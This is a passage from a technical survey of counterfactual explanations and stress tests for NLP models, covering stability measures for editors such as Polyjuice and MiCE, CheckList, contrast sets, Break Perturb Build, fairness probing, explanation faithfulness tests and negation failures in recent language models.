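A counterfactual's distance from the input explained at most 6% of the variation in invalidation on five of the six data sets, and 17% on the sixth. Earlier researchers had recommended more distant counterfactuals because these should lie deeper inside the target class. That works when there is one straight boundary, but a neural network's boundary bends, so moving away from one part of it can bring the counterfactual closer to another.

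Stable Neighbor Search starts from an existing counterfactual and looks nearby for a point c that maximises

∫ σ(t · c) dt, with t running from 0 to 1,

where σ is the network's confidence in the target class. The integral is large if confidence is high along much of the line from zero to c. The aim is to find a point where the network is confident and its output changes slowly, so that small shifts of the boundary do little harm. Black and colleagues describe the resulting distances as low, but on the home equity loans the distance grew about fifteenfold.

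The search does not carry over directly to text, because there is no line of intermediate sentences between nothing and "The film was exciting." The invalidation rate does carry over, since it only requires classifying the edited text with retrained models. For "The movie was boring.", the result would depend on what caused the classifier's mistake. If the random seed caused it, most retrained models would probably not repeat it. If "movie" was common in favourable training reviews, they might all repeat it. An edit that stays valid after retraining therefore has not necessarily changed the meaning.

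The rate also does not take the original text into account. If a retrained classifier labels both "The film was boring." and "The film was exciting." positive, the counterfactual counts as consistent, although the pair no longer explains anything. Some of the definitions that Jiang and colleagues collected avoid this by also requiring the prediction for the original text to stay the same.

They also list a related requirement, robustness to noisy execution, which means that the label should stay the same after a small change to the counterfactual itself. In the tabular version, an applicant told to earn £55,000 should also succeed with £55,100. A textual version could test whether "The film was exciting." keeps its label when someone adds a comma or a space.

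### Keeping the luck the same

In causal inference, a counterfactual concerns what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) defines stability for counterfactuals about random processes. Suppose a language model continues "The film was" by drawing "boring" at random from its word probabilities. The counterfactual question is which word it would have drawn if the probabilities had been different but the random noise had been the same.

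To give "the same luck" an exact meaning, they write the draw as

Y = the j that maximises log pⱼ + gⱼ,

where pⱼ is the probability of option j and the gⱼ are independent random numbers from the Gumbel distribution. With this distribution, each option wins exactly as often as its probability says. The counterfactual keeps the numbers gⱼ and replaces the probabilities.

Take two words with noise values of 0.2 for "boring" and 0.5 for "exciting".

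| Probabilities (boring, exciting) | Score of "boring" | Score of "exciting" | Word drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| original: 0.6, 0.4 | −0.51 + 0.2 = −0.31 | −0.92 + 0.5 = −0.42 | boring |
| altered: 0.7, 0.3 | −0.36 + 0.2 = −0.16 | −1.20 + 0.5 = −0.70 | boring |
| altered: 0.5, 0.5 | −0.69 + 0.2 = −0.49 | −0.69 + 0.5 = −0.19 | exciting |

If the original text contained "boring" and that word becomes more probable, the counterfactual text must also contain it, whatever the noise was. A fresh draw would still produce "exciting" 30% of the time. If the two words instead become equally likely, "boring" may change to "exciting". Out of 100 original draws, 60 give "boring", and 50 of these still give it with the new odds. The other 10 switch, so a text that contained "boring" has a 10/60 chance, or about 17%, of containing "exciting" instead, compared with 50% for a fresh draw.

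The general condition, counterfactual stability, is that the outcome can switch from i to j only if

p′ⱼ / pⱼ > p′ᵢ / pᵢ,

where p′ is the altered probability. Suppose "boring", "exciting" and "long" go from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1. The ratios are 0.8, 1.67 and 0.5. "Boring" may turn into "exciting" but not into "long", which lost even more ground. Oberst and Sontag prove that the Gumbel construction always meets this condition. With the noise fixed, an alternative can overtake the observed outcome only by gaining on it.

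Data cannot show that a random process works this way, so researchers have to choose stability as an assumption. Another mechanism can have the same probabilities as the Gumbel version before and after the change and still violate the condition. For example, it could draw one number between 0 and 1 and assign each word an interval as long as its probability. If the intervals come in the order "boring", "long", "exciting", the number 0.45 originally falls within "boring", which covers 0 to 0.5. After the change, "boring" ends at 0.4 and "long" covers 0.4 to 0.5, so the same number gives "long".

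For a language model, the researcher can build the sampler, so the assumption is easier to justify. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) applies the construction token by token. The method needs little extra memory because storing the state of the random number generator is enough to recreate the noise. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) also handles text whose noise nobody recorded, using hindsight Gumbel sampling to draw noise values compatible with the observed words. A researcher can then ask how the same sentence would have read if the model's internal workings had been altered. Sampling again from the altered model would mix the effect of the alteration with new randomness.

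These texts have no target label and do not explain a classifier, so counterfactual stability does not measure whether Polyjuice or MiCE is a stable editor. A researcher could still use the technique to help test an editor, by giving it "The film was boring." and "The film was dull." with the same noise. Different edits would then be less likely to result from chance alone. The control would weaken after the first difference, because the same noise would then apply to different sentences.

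### Polyjuice and MiCE on restaurant reviews

El Zini and Awad (2022), in *Beyond Model Interpretability*, adapted three measures from tabular data to text: proximity, connectedness and stability. They trained Polyjuice and MiCE on film reviews and tested them on 977 restaurant reviews. They measured all distances as cosine distances between text embeddings from a language model such as GPT-2.

They use "proximity" for closeness to real texts with the target label. Their formula is

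P(c) = d(x, c) / min d(x, r), with the minimum over real texts r that have the target label.

If the edited review is 0.1 away from the original and the nearest real positive review is 0.4 away, the score is 0.25. Polyjuice's scores were mostly below 0.2 and MiCE's tended to be higher. Polyjuice therefore stayed closer to the originals, but El Zini and Awad interpreted MiCE's higher scores as better proximity. The formula doesn't compare the edited review with real positive reviews, so it cannot show whether the edit resembles them. El Zini and Awad tested this separately by checking for outliers. With a moderate number of neighbours, almost none of Polyjuice's texts counted as outliers, while some of MiCE's did. With very few neighbours, many texts were outliers, especially Polyjuice's.

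Connectedness requires a chain of texts in which each is close to the next and all have the same predicted label. In Sokol and colleagues' version, the chain leads from the counterfactual to a known example of the target class without crossing a decision boundary. El Zini and Awad describe it as leading from the original to the counterfactual, which is impossible because a valid counterfactual has a different label from the original. Using a clustering algorithm with strict settings, they found that about half of the edited texts from each editor were connected. Looser settings raised the share, more for Polyjuice than for the other editor.

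Their definition of stability divides the distance between two counterfactuals by the distance between the inputs:

max d(c, c̃) / d(x, x̃), over all texts x̃ close to x.

An editor is stable if this ratio stays below a fixed bound. Unlike Artelt and colleagues' average, the maximum reveals a single bad case, and the division accounts for how much the input changed.

El Zini and Awad's experiment did not quite measure this. They plotted the two distances against each other, fitted a line and concluded from its bounded slope that both editors were stable. But a fitted line describes the typical case, and its slope will be finite for almost any sample. The spread around the line is more informative, and it was smaller for Polyjuice. For inputs less than 0.2 apart, however, Polyjuice was more stable when the target was "positive", and MiCE was more stable when it was "negative". Polyjuice's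 overall advantage appeared at greater distances, where it is less clear that the counterfactuals should be similar.

They also altered inputs adversarially while keeping their meaning similar, and compared the counterfactuals for the original and altered inputs on 300 reviews. Polyjuice's counterfactuals changed less than MiCE's. MiCE's also became less like real reviews, while connectedness hardly changed for either editor.

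El Zini and Awad attribute Polyjuice's advantage to its use of latent representations, and partly to its not using gradients. Neither explanation is well supported. They also say both editors are stable because they don't use gradients, although MiCE uses gradients to choose which words to mask. Both editors rely on language models, and measuring distance with GPT-2 embeddings may favour Polyjuice, which is a version of GPT-2. A simpler explanation is that Polyjuice never uses the classifier. A change in the input can affect Polyjuice's edit only through the wording, whereas it can also affect MiCE's edit by altering the classifier's behaviour.

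### Feeding an editor its own output

All these tests need a second input, a second run or a second model. *Counterfactuals of Counterfactuals* (Filandrianos, Dervakos et al., 2023) instead feeds the editor's output back to it as input. The idea comes from back-translation, in which a text is translated into another language and back to check for errors.

If an editor has turned text A into B, then A is a known text with another label at distance d(A, B) from B. An editor that looks for the smallest edit should therefore be able to leave B again with an edit no larger than the first. Filandrianos and colleagues define the inconsistency of an editor f for a text x as

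inc(f, x) = relu[d(f(f(x)), f(x)) − d(f(x), x)],

where relu replaces negative numbers with zero and d is the number of changed words. A positive value means that the second edit was larger than the first, even though the way back was available.

Suppose an editor makes these edits in turn.

| Round | Result | Words changed |
|---|---|---|
| start | The film was boring. | |
| 1 | The film was exciting. | 1 |
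| 2 | The film put me to sleep. | 4 |
| 3 | The film put me at ease. | 2 |

The second edit replaces two words and adds two. Restoring "boring" would have taken one, so inc is 4 − 1 = 3. The third edit is smaller than the second, which gives 2 − 4 = −2, and relu turns this into 0. A negative difference earns no credit, because the editor might simply have changed too little to reach the other label. Averaging over n rounds gives

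inc@n = (1/n) · Σ inc(f, fᵢ(x)), with i running from 0 to n − 1,

where fᵢ(x) is the text after i edits. In the example, inc@1 is 3 and inc@2 is (3 + 0)/2 = 1.5.

Filandrianos and colleagues tested MiCE, Polyjuice and TextFooler on 500 IMDb film reviews and on newsgroup posts. TextFooler is an adversarial method that replaces influential words with synonyms.

| Measure | MiCE | Polyjuice | TextFooler |
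|---|---|---|---|
| film reviews, inc@1 | 0.86 | 6.21 | 0.01 |
| film reviews, inc@2 | 5.95 | 4.65 | 0.33 |
| film reviews, inc@9 | 4.73 | 2.22 | 0.49 |
| newsgroup posts, inc@1 | 11.11 | 0.99 | 0.04 |
| newsgroup posts, inc@2 | 7.97 | 1.29 | 0.55 |
| newsgroup posts, inc@9 | 6.11 | 1.21 | 0.46 |

On the film reviews, MiCE looks consistent after one return and much less consistent after two. Since inc@2 is an average, the second comparison alone must contribute about 2 × 5.95 − 0.86, or 11 words. The same calculation gives about 2 words for the third. In later rounds too, MiCE needs more changes to leave the original label than to return to it.

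This is probably because MiCE leaves much of the original sentiment in place. After its edit from 7/10 to 4/10, for example, the new label depended on a single token, and a small edit would restore the old one. The number of words changed in the first edit does not measure how easily the label can be reversed.

Repeated editing also affects how often the label changes at all.

| Flip rate | MiCE | Polyjuice | TextFooler |
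|---|---|---|---|
| film reviews, round 1 | 1.000 | 0.875 | 0.620 |
| film reviews, round 9 | 0.856 | 0.968 | 0.787 |
| newsgroup posts, round 1 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| newsgroup posts, round 9 | 0.836 | 0.968 | 0.89 |

MiCE's perfect first-round score on film reviews therefore does not mean that it can change the label of any text. But by the ninth round, its inputs are texts it has already edited eight times, which users are unlikely to submit, so the fall from 1.000 to 0.856 is weaker evidence about ordinary reviews.

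MiCE's later texts also became more predictable to a version of GPT-2 trained on film reviews, but slightly less predictable to the general version. Filandrianos and colleagues suspect a form of overfitting, in which each round makes the wording more typical of reviews.

### When a positive score proves a better edit

Filandrianos and colleagues argue that a positive inc proves the editor missed a smaller edit. The original text A can be that edit only if the editor can get from B back to A, the distance is the same in both directions, and A has a label the editor is now allowed to target.

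They assume that all edits are reversible. This is true of strings, because any text can replace any other, but a particular editor may not be able to reverse its own edits. Polyjuice removed over 70% of the text in 83% of its first two edits on film reviews, and the average length fell from 204 tokens to 29. To return to the original, it would have to regenerate about 175 deleted tokens. TextFooler's restrictions can also allow a substitution but block its reverse, since one word may be among another's closest synonyms but not vice versa. In such cases, a positive score shows that a smaller edit exists, but not that this editor should have found it.

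The formula also penalizes Polyjuice's deletions too little. If the first edit removes 175 words and the second changes 20, the difference is −155 and the score is zero. Polyjuice's inc falls over the rounds partly because there is little text left to change. Reports of a low inc should include the size of the first edit.

The word-level Levenshtein distance they used is symmetric, because every insertion in one direction is a deletion in the other. The common version that divides by the length of the starting text loses this symmetry. Changing "The film was boring." to "The film kept me awake." gives a distance of 3/4, or 0.75, while the reverse gives 3/5, or 0.60. With this version, an editor that exactly reversed its first edit could still receive a positive score if that edit had shortened the text.

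The condition about labels is the weakest point. With two labels and a successful first edit, any second edit must target the original label. With several labels, MiCE might turn a post about hockey into one about baseball, then target "medicine". The original hockey post is no longer a valid answer, so its closeness to the baseball post does not show that MiCE missed an edit. Filandrianos and colleagues themselves suggest that MiCE's high scores on newsgroup posts probably come from its need for a specific target. Those scores, including the 11.11, therefore do not prove that MiCE missed edits. The argument would hold if the second edit had to target the original label.

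Failed edits also break the condition. When no candidate changed the label, the experiment continued with the candidate closest to the original. TextFooler failed on about 38% of the film reviews in the first round, so its inc@1 of 0.01 partly reflects tiny edits that never changed the label. Its later scores are also low, and its flip rate rises, so it may well be the most consistent of the three. But the table doesn't show how much of its low inc comes from consistency and how much from failed edits. Reporting inc only for successful edits would be more informative.

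Finally, inc measures only whether edits stay small. An editor can score zero without ever returning to an earlier text, for example by replacing "boring" with "exciting", then "exciting" with "dull", then "dull" with "great". The measure detects weak searches rather than instability in any of the four senses.

### Stable explanations of erratic models

Suppose a classifier labels both "The film was boring." and "The film was dull." negative. Replacing "film" with "movie" changes the label of the review with "boring" but not of the one with "dull". Replacing the adjective with "exciting" changes both labels. An editor that reveals the strange dependence on "film" returns "The movie was boring." for the first review and "The film was exciting." for the second. These outputs differ by two words, although the inputs differ by only one. An editor that always changes the adjective returns "The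 film was exciting." both times and has an instability of zero.

All these edits are valid and change one word, so the editor that hides the problem scores higher on the usual measures. Its explanations are true, since the adjective does affect both predictions, but a developer who saw only these would conclude that the classifier reacts sensibly to tone. The objection that stability can conceal erratic behaviour is therefore correct for similar inputs.

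Artelt and colleagues leave the robustness of the model aside, so their score cannot distinguish an unreliable editor from one that accurately reflects an unreliable classifier. Sokol and colleagues criticise the field more generally for judging explanations without regard to the quality of the models they explain. Black and colleagues likewise conclude that good explanations require good models. In their tests on the Taiwanese credit data, a new random seed invalidated 72% of the closest counterfactuals. Their correction lowered this to 4%, which helps an applicant who needs advice that will still hold next year. The 72% matters more to an auditor, because it shows how much the classifier's nearest boundary depends on chance.

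The objection matters little when stability is tested with repeated runs. With the same input and the same deterministic classifier, each candidate gets the same label in every run, so any variation comes from the editor. The editor may still be choosing at random between equally good edits, which is a reason to show several of them.

For similar inputs, one could compare the editor with the smallest valid edits instead of with zero:

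excess instability = E[d(c, c̃)] − E[d(c*, c̃*)],

where c* and c̃* are the closest valid counterfactuals for x and x̃. A clearly positive value would point to an unstable editor. A clearly negative one would be a warning that the editor smooths over irregularities in the model. Mayne and colleagues' exhaustive tables of houses would allow this calculation, though one would need a rule for ties.

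For ordinary text, nobody can find the closest valid counterfactual with certainty. A researcher can still measure the classifier's erratic behaviour without an editor, by rewriting each review in ways that preserve its meaning and counting how often the label changes. If replacing "film" with "movie" changes the label, the count includes that change, however stable the explanations are. None of the studies that Jiang and colleagues surveyed included an experiment with users, so they did not test how much either kind of instability affects people who read explanations.

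## How stress tests use controlled edits

To explain a prediction, an editor needs only the explained model's label for the edited text. A stress test also needs the correct label, which the model cannot supply. The model fails on an edited text c when its label f(c) differs from the true label y*(c), as happened with the toy classifier on "The film was barely boring." and "The movie was boring."

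A tester can sometimes check a model without knowing the complete answer, as long as they know that the label should stay the same or that one particular answer must be wrong. This knowledge comes from people, rules or other models, all of which are sometimes wrong.

Controlling the edit matters because developers can't tell what caused a wrong prediction from the prediction alone. Suppose a classifier mislabels "Nobody I know, not even my patient brother, found this film exciting." The cause could be the word "nobody", the long insertion or the mention of the brother. If the classifier labels "The film was exciting." correctly but mislabels "The film was not exciting.", negation is the likely cause. Madaan and colleagues therefore want each test case to come from a known control, so that developers can see which controls lead to many failures and create training examples for them. Developers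 can also count failures by control code with Polyjuice.

A fair comparison between models also requires testing each one on the same edits, since otherwise a difference in scores may come from the texts. The GYC paper proposes the method as a source of test cases, but its search can return a different text, or none, on the next run, so testers would have to generate the cases once and store them.

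### CheckList's three types of test

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) borrows from software engineering the practice of testing what a program does without looking at how it works. Its toolkit, CheckList, gives the user a table to fill in. The rows are abilities, such as handling negation, recognising names or following the order of events, and the columns are types of test.

A minimum functionality test consists of simple texts with known labels. The user writes a template such as "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}." and lists words for each gap. Three negations, four verbs and five things would produce 60 sentences, such as "I didn't love the food.", and all 60 should count as negative. Google's sentiment service failed on 76.4% of the sentences in such a test.

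An invariance test edits existing texts in ways that should not change the prediction. For example, replacing "Cuba" with "Canada" in a tweet to an airline should not alter its sentiment. Google's service failed in 20.8% of these cases, meaning that the label changed and its probability moved by more than 0.1.

A directional test specifies which way the output may move. If someone adds "You are lame." to a tweet, the sentiment should not become more positive. A rise of more than 0.1 counted as a failure, and Google's service failed in 34.6% of cases.

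Invariance and directional tests are easy to create because they work on unlabelled texts. But a model that calls every tweet negative would pass both of the tests just described, so minimum functionality tests are needed to catch it.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested three commercial services and two research models (BERT and RoBERTa) that they had trained on film reviews. These are some of the failure rates.

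| Test sentence | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| That is a private aircraft. | 0.0% | 7.6% | 4.8% | 94.6% | 81.8% |
| This aircraft is not private. | 40.4% | 39.6% | 74.2% | 98.4% | 95.4% |
| The food is not poor. | 18.8% | 54.2% | 29.4% | 13.2% | 2.6% |
| I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't. | 100.0% | 90.4% | 100.0% | 84.8% | 7.2% |
| I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great. | 98.4% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 74.0% | 30.2% |

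The first two rows show why a test needs a comparison without the edit. BERT's failure rate was 98.4% on negated neutral sentences, but it was almost as high on neutral sentences without a negation, so negation explains little of it. BERT's training data contained only positive and negative labels. The failure rate of Amazon's service rose from 4.8% without negation to 74.2% with it, so negation caused the increase.

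These problems did not show up in ordinary test data. BERT was right on 91.5% of the film-review sentences that contained some form of negation, and RoBERTa on 93.9%. Both models had surpassed human accuracy at detecting duplicate questions, yet BERT failed on 98% of pairs such as "Is it unhealthy to eat after 10pm?" and "Is it unhealthy to eat before 10pm?", which it treated as duplicates.

### Whether CheckList helps testers

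Ribeiro and colleagues also studied how the team behind Microsoft's sentiment service used CheckList. The team spent about five hours with it, thought of roughly 30 tests and found many bugs it hadn't known about, although it already had its own benchmarks for abilities such as negation.

In a more controlled study, 18 people with experience in NLP had two hours to test BERT on the duplicate questions. A third worked unaided, a third received the list of abilities, and a third received both the list and the templates.

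| Average per person | Unaided | List of abilities | List and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| examples per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198.0 |
| abilities covered | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| bugs worth fixing | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

Most of the increase in bugs found came from the list. The templates multiplied the number of examples by about 40 but added less than one bug per person, well within the variation between participants. The exact numbers are not very reliable because each group had only six people and participants rated their own bugs, though a new person who rated the same bugs reached nearly the same totals.

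### Contrast sets and the consistency score

Template sentences are simple and artificial. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) instead had experts edit existing test examples to fill gaps in the data. In one natural language inference collection, the words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never appear in pairs where one sentence follows from the other. A model can treat these words as a hint that the sentence doesn't follow, which raises its score on a test set from the same collection.

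They define the correct local decision boundary around a text x as the set

{(x′, y′) : d(x, x′) < ε},

which contains every text x′ within a small distance ε of x, together with its correct label y′. A contrast set is any sample from this set, usually one in which the labels differ from the original's. In practice, the experts' judgement replaces both the distance d and the sampling method. One original sentence has an astronaut following a normal career "once she was picked" by NASA. Replacing "once" with "before" reverses the order of the events. The experts edit without looking at a model's predictions, so that the set is not biased towards one model's mistakes.

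A model is consistent on a contrast set only if it labels every text in it correctly, including the original. In a set with "The film was boring.", "The film was exciting." and "The film was barely boring.", the toy classifier gets the first two right and the third wrong, so the whole set counts as a failure. If a model gets 3, 3, 2 and 2 texts right in four sets of three, its accuracy is 10/12, or 83%, while its consistency is 2/4, or 50%. If both mistakes were in the same set, accuracy would stay at 83% and consistency would rise to 75%.

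Gardner and colleagues built contrast sets for ten data sets and tested a strong model of the time on each.

| Data set | Task | Original test | Contrast sets | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLVR2 | is a sentence about two images true? | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
| IMDb | sentiment of film reviews | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| MATRES | order of events | 73.2 | 63.3 | 40.6 |
| UD English | which word a phrase belongs to | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |
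| PERSPECTRUM | does an argument support a claim? | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
| DROP | questions that need arithmetic | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| Quoref | whom or what a passage refers to | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 |
| ROPES | applying a passage to a new situation | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 |
| BoolQ | yes/no questions | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| MC-TACO | common sense about time | 38.0 | 14.0 | 8.0 |

The scores are percentages, but the measures differ between tasks. Consistency scores also depend on set size. A model that is right 80% of the time, independently for each text, would be consistent on 64% of sets with two texts but only 26% of those with six. The IMDb sets have two texts and the BoolQ sets nearly six on average, so their consistency scores are not comparable.

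On IMDb, the model was wrong on 6.2% of the original reviews and 15.8% of the edited ones. These add up to 22.0%, almost the same as the 22.2% of pairs on which it was inconsistent. Assuming that the 6.2% also holds for the reviews that the experts edited, the model almost never got both members of a pair wrong. Since the edit reverses the correct label, getting exactly one wrong means giving both the same label, so in nearly all the failures the prediction did not change after the edit.

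The UD English result has a similar cause. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase starting with "with" modifies "talks", but in "They demanded talks with great urgency" it modifies "demanded". Gardner and colleagues conclude that the parser mostly attached the phrase to the same word regardless of what came after "with".

Models could score lower on the edited texts because those texts are harder. Gardner and colleagues tested themselves on four of the data sets, and nobody judged their own edits. Their scores fell by 0.4 points on IMDb, 1.2 on PERSPECTRUM and 3.0 on ROPES, much less than the models' scores did. On Quoref the human scores fell by 6.8 points, so part of the model's 15.1-point drop there may come from harder or less clear examples.

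A poor result on a contrast set proves that the model's boundary is wrong somewhere near the original text, but a model can score perfectly and still be wrong nearby, because the experts cannot cover every nearby text. Most edits took one to three minutes each, and those for the parser took about 15 minutes. Gardner and colleagues advise against automating the edits, because an automated editor that could reliably move a text across the correct boundary would usually have to be able to do the task already.

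### Break, Perturb, Build

*Break, Perturb, Build* (Geva, Wolfson and Berant, 2021) automates controlled edits for questions about a passage, such as how many more native Hindi speakers than native Kannada speakers there are. The method edits a list of reasoning steps instead of the question itself, so a rule can often determine the new answer.

1. A language model breaks the question into steps: find the Hindi speakers, find the Kannada speakers, count each group, and take the difference of the two counts.
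2. A rule alters one step. Here it replaces "difference" with "sum".
3. A second language model turns the altered steps into a new question, which asks how many Hindi and Kannada speakers there are in total.
4. The program derives the new answer from the old one.

For the last step, suppose the original answer is 30. The program searches the passage for two numbers that differ by 30. If it finds only 70 and 40, the new answer is their sum, 110. If several pairs differ by 30, the program doesn't use this shortcut, because any of them could be the pair in the question. The sum of two counts still cannot be smaller than their difference, so any answer below 30 is wrong, though an answer of 30 or more is not necessarily right.

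Other alterations use different rules. For example, if the original question asks which of two singers is younger and the new one asks which is older, the answer becomes the other singer. Where no rule applies, another language model answers the new question step by step. It supplied 5.8% of the answers for DROP but 61.8% for HotpotQA, a set of questions that combine facts from several paragraphs. Using a model this way partly creates the circularity that Gardner and colleagues warned about, though single steps are easier to answer than the whole question.

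Geva and colleagues had three crowdworkers check each example and accepted those that a majority approved. The workers checked more than 1,200 examples for DROP and as many for HotpotQA.

| Alteration | Valid, DROP | Valid, HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| turn a "how many" question into a yes/no comparison | 97.2% | 98.0% |
| replace the last step with arithmetic or a yes/no question | 55.1% | 84.5% |
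| swap sum and difference | 79.6% | none generated |
| turn "are both" into "are neither" | none generated | 97.6% |
| swap highest and lowest | 90.2% | 88.5% |
| remove a step | 82.4% | 85.8% |

Checking an example took a median of 31 seconds, far less time than writing one. The next table gives results for models that Geva and colleagues had trained on the data set in question. TASE and READER are question-answering models, and IIRC is a third data set. The first three scores are F1, which measures the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one.

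| Model and data set | Original questions | All generated questions | Questions approved by people | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TASE, DROP | 83.5 | 54.8 | 65.9 | 35.7 |
| TASE, IIRC | 69.9 | 33.7 | 45.0 | 24.3 |
| READER, HotpotQA | 82.2 | 49.9 | 58.1 | 43.1 |

Each question comes from a known alteration, so the failures are easy to sort. On DROP, TASE lost about 30 points when edits swapped sum and difference, and almost 50 when they removed a step. The second result is surprising if the model reasons through the steps, since the shorter question should be easier.

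Low scores do not always reflect weak reasoning. UnifiedQA, a model trained on many kinds of questions, scored 34.9 on the generated DROP questions but only 8.1 after further training on DROP. About 92% of the generated questions were yes/no comparisons, which DROP does not contain, so much of the fall probably occurred because the model had stopped answering "yes" or "no". Geva and colleagues left these questions out when they tested TASE on DROP.

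### Stability in a test

Wang and colleagues cite the contrast sets paper and Break, Perturb, Build for stability, but neither measures it in any of the four senses described earlier. The consistency score usually requires the prediction to change when the text does, and it evaluates the explained model, not the editor. Of the tests so far, CheckList's invariance test comes closest to a stability requirement, but Wang and colleagues cite CheckList for controllability.

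Their brief remark that such properties stabilise generation most plausibly means that the editing procedure should be fixed in advance. Geva and colleagues use a library of rules, and Gardner and colleagues ask experts to list the phenomena of interest before they start. Two teams following the same procedure should then at least test the same abilities.

This is a weak form of repeatability. Two experts could turn the same film review into quite different texts, and neither paper reports how much the scores would change with another expert. Break, Perturb, Build draws the comparison values for yes/no questions at random. Storing the finished test set solves the practical problem, because every model then receives the same texts even if the editor was unstable.

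### Changing a sensitive attribute

A fairness probe is an invariance test in which the edit removes or replaces a reference to a group of people. If a filter for toxic comments gives "Muslim" and "Jewish" versions of a harmless comment very different scores, its scores probably depend on the group mentioned. Ribeiro and colleagues built a simple version from templates. Given passages such as "John is not a doctor, Mary is." and the question "Who is a doctor?", BERT wrongly chose the man in 89.1% of cases. When the woman was not the doctor, it wrongly chose her in only 3.2%. With "secretary" the pattern reversed, and the error rate was 4.0% when the man was the wrong answer and 60.5% when the woman was.

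*Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* applies the idea to real internet comments. The researchers gave LaMDA, a Google dialogue model, instructions such as "make this not about Muslims". They compared its edits with those made by deleting words on a list, by replacing those words with Christian terms, and by Polyjuice. People then rated the edited versions of comments that mentioned Islam.

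| Editor | Fluent | Reference removed | Same true label | Usable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| deletion | 46.6% | 87.6% | 99.5% | 33.0% |
| substitution | 96.5% | 88.7% | 100.0% | 84.5% |
| Polyjuice | 71.2% | 15.4% | 88.8% | 10.5% |
| LaMDA | 95.7% | 71.1% | 96.3% | 62.3% |

A usable text had to meet the first three conditions and keep enough of the original meaning. The third condition provides the known answer. The researchers started only from comments that people had rated as harmless. If they had started from toxic comments, removing a slur could have made a comment harmless, and a changed score would have been correct.

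Substitution looks best in the table, but how well it works depends on the group. Only 35% of the substitutions were usable on comments about transgender people. For example, replacing "transgender athletes" with "cisgender athletes" still refers to the same debate. LaMDA could make less obvious changes, such as replacing "transgender" with "left-handed" in a comment about how some people are born.

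The researchers ran the usable texts through Perspective API, a commercial toxicity classifier. Its score, which runs from 0 to 1, fell by an average of 0.08 after substitution, 0.15 after LaMDA's edits and 0.17 after deletion. The smaller fall after substitution may mean that the classifier treats mentions of Christianity and Islam as similarly toxic, so swapping one for the other hides its sensitivity to both. But the averages cover different sets of comments, because each editing method succeeded on different ones.

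### Inserted words and stated reasons

Some models give an explanation with each prediction. *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues, 2023) tests these explanations by inserting words into the input until the prediction changes. If the new explanation mentions none of the inserted words, it counts as unfaithful.

In one example, the first sentence describes a man in a black suit playing an instrument, and the second reads "A tall person in a suit." The model labeled the relation neutral, since the man might not be tall. Inserting "blue" before "suit" in the second sentence changed the prediction to contradiction. That prediction is reasonable because the suit is black, but the model's explanation was "A man is not a tall person."

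This test sets an expectation for the explanation, so the tester doesn't need to know the correct label. Atanasova and colleagues trained a MiCE-style editor that tried four candidates at each of four positions. They also added the same number of random adjectives and adverbs. They applied the test to four ways of training a T5 model to predict and explain. For natural language inference, they found an insertion that changed the prediction but wasn't mentioned in the explanation for 31% to 37% of all inputs, depending on the training. For multiple-choice common-sense questions, the range was 49% to 59%.

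One successful insertion out of 32 is enough to count against the model, so these figures do not measure how often explanations are unfaithful in ordinary use. A longer search would find more failures. The inserted word may also have changed the prediction indirectly, by making the model rely on another part of the sentence, and an explanation that mentions that part could then be accurate. Atanasova and colleagues think this is rare but did not test it. Checking explanations for the inserted words themselves was fair here, since one of the researchers read 800 cases and found no paraphrases of them. A bigger weakness is that a model could pass by repeating the whole input in every explanation.

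### Negation in 2026

Larger language models have long since surpassed the ones in these experiments, but negation still causes errors. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) inserted "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means" into questions from six benchmarks. For example, "What is the capital of Spain?" becomes "What is not the capital of Spain?", to which "Paris" is an acceptable answer and "Madrid" is not. As with the constraints in Break, Perturb, Build, the tester only has to know that the old answer is now wrong. The scores in the last column cover only the questions that the model answered correctly in their original form.

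| Model | Original questions answered correctly | Answer changed after negation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.3% | 28.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 32.6% | 39.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 41.9% | 47.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 44.8% | 62.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.3% | 48.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54.3% | 60.3% |

When the models changed their answer, the new one was of the right type in 87% to 98% of cases. They repeated the old answer more often when they had been more confident of it, although higher confidence should make an answer easier to avoid. Yoon and colleagues examined the internals of four of the open models and found that negation mainly weakens the original answer and strengthens a favourite alternative, such as "Paris". A model can therefore still repeat the original answer if its support was strong to begin with.

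The BERT model that Ribeiro and colleagues tested on reading passages in 2020 failed every time on questions like "Who is not an actor?", so this failure persists in a milder form. However, people rarely ask questions such as which city is not the capital of Spain, and a model may sometimes treat "not" as a mistake. The results also do not show that a current model would misread "The food is not poor.", and they do not cover the strongest OpenAI or Anthropic models.

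*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) also reports dramatically different accuracy depending on whether the same negation appears as a prefix or as the word "not". Because the meaning stays the same, this is a failed invariance test. The paper cites a 2026 audit in which open-source models endorsed prohibited actions 77% of the time under a simple negation and 100% under a compound one. It also cites an earlier study in which larger models without instruction training were no better than smaller ones at detecting negation, or even worse. The three Gemma models, which have had such training, improve with size.

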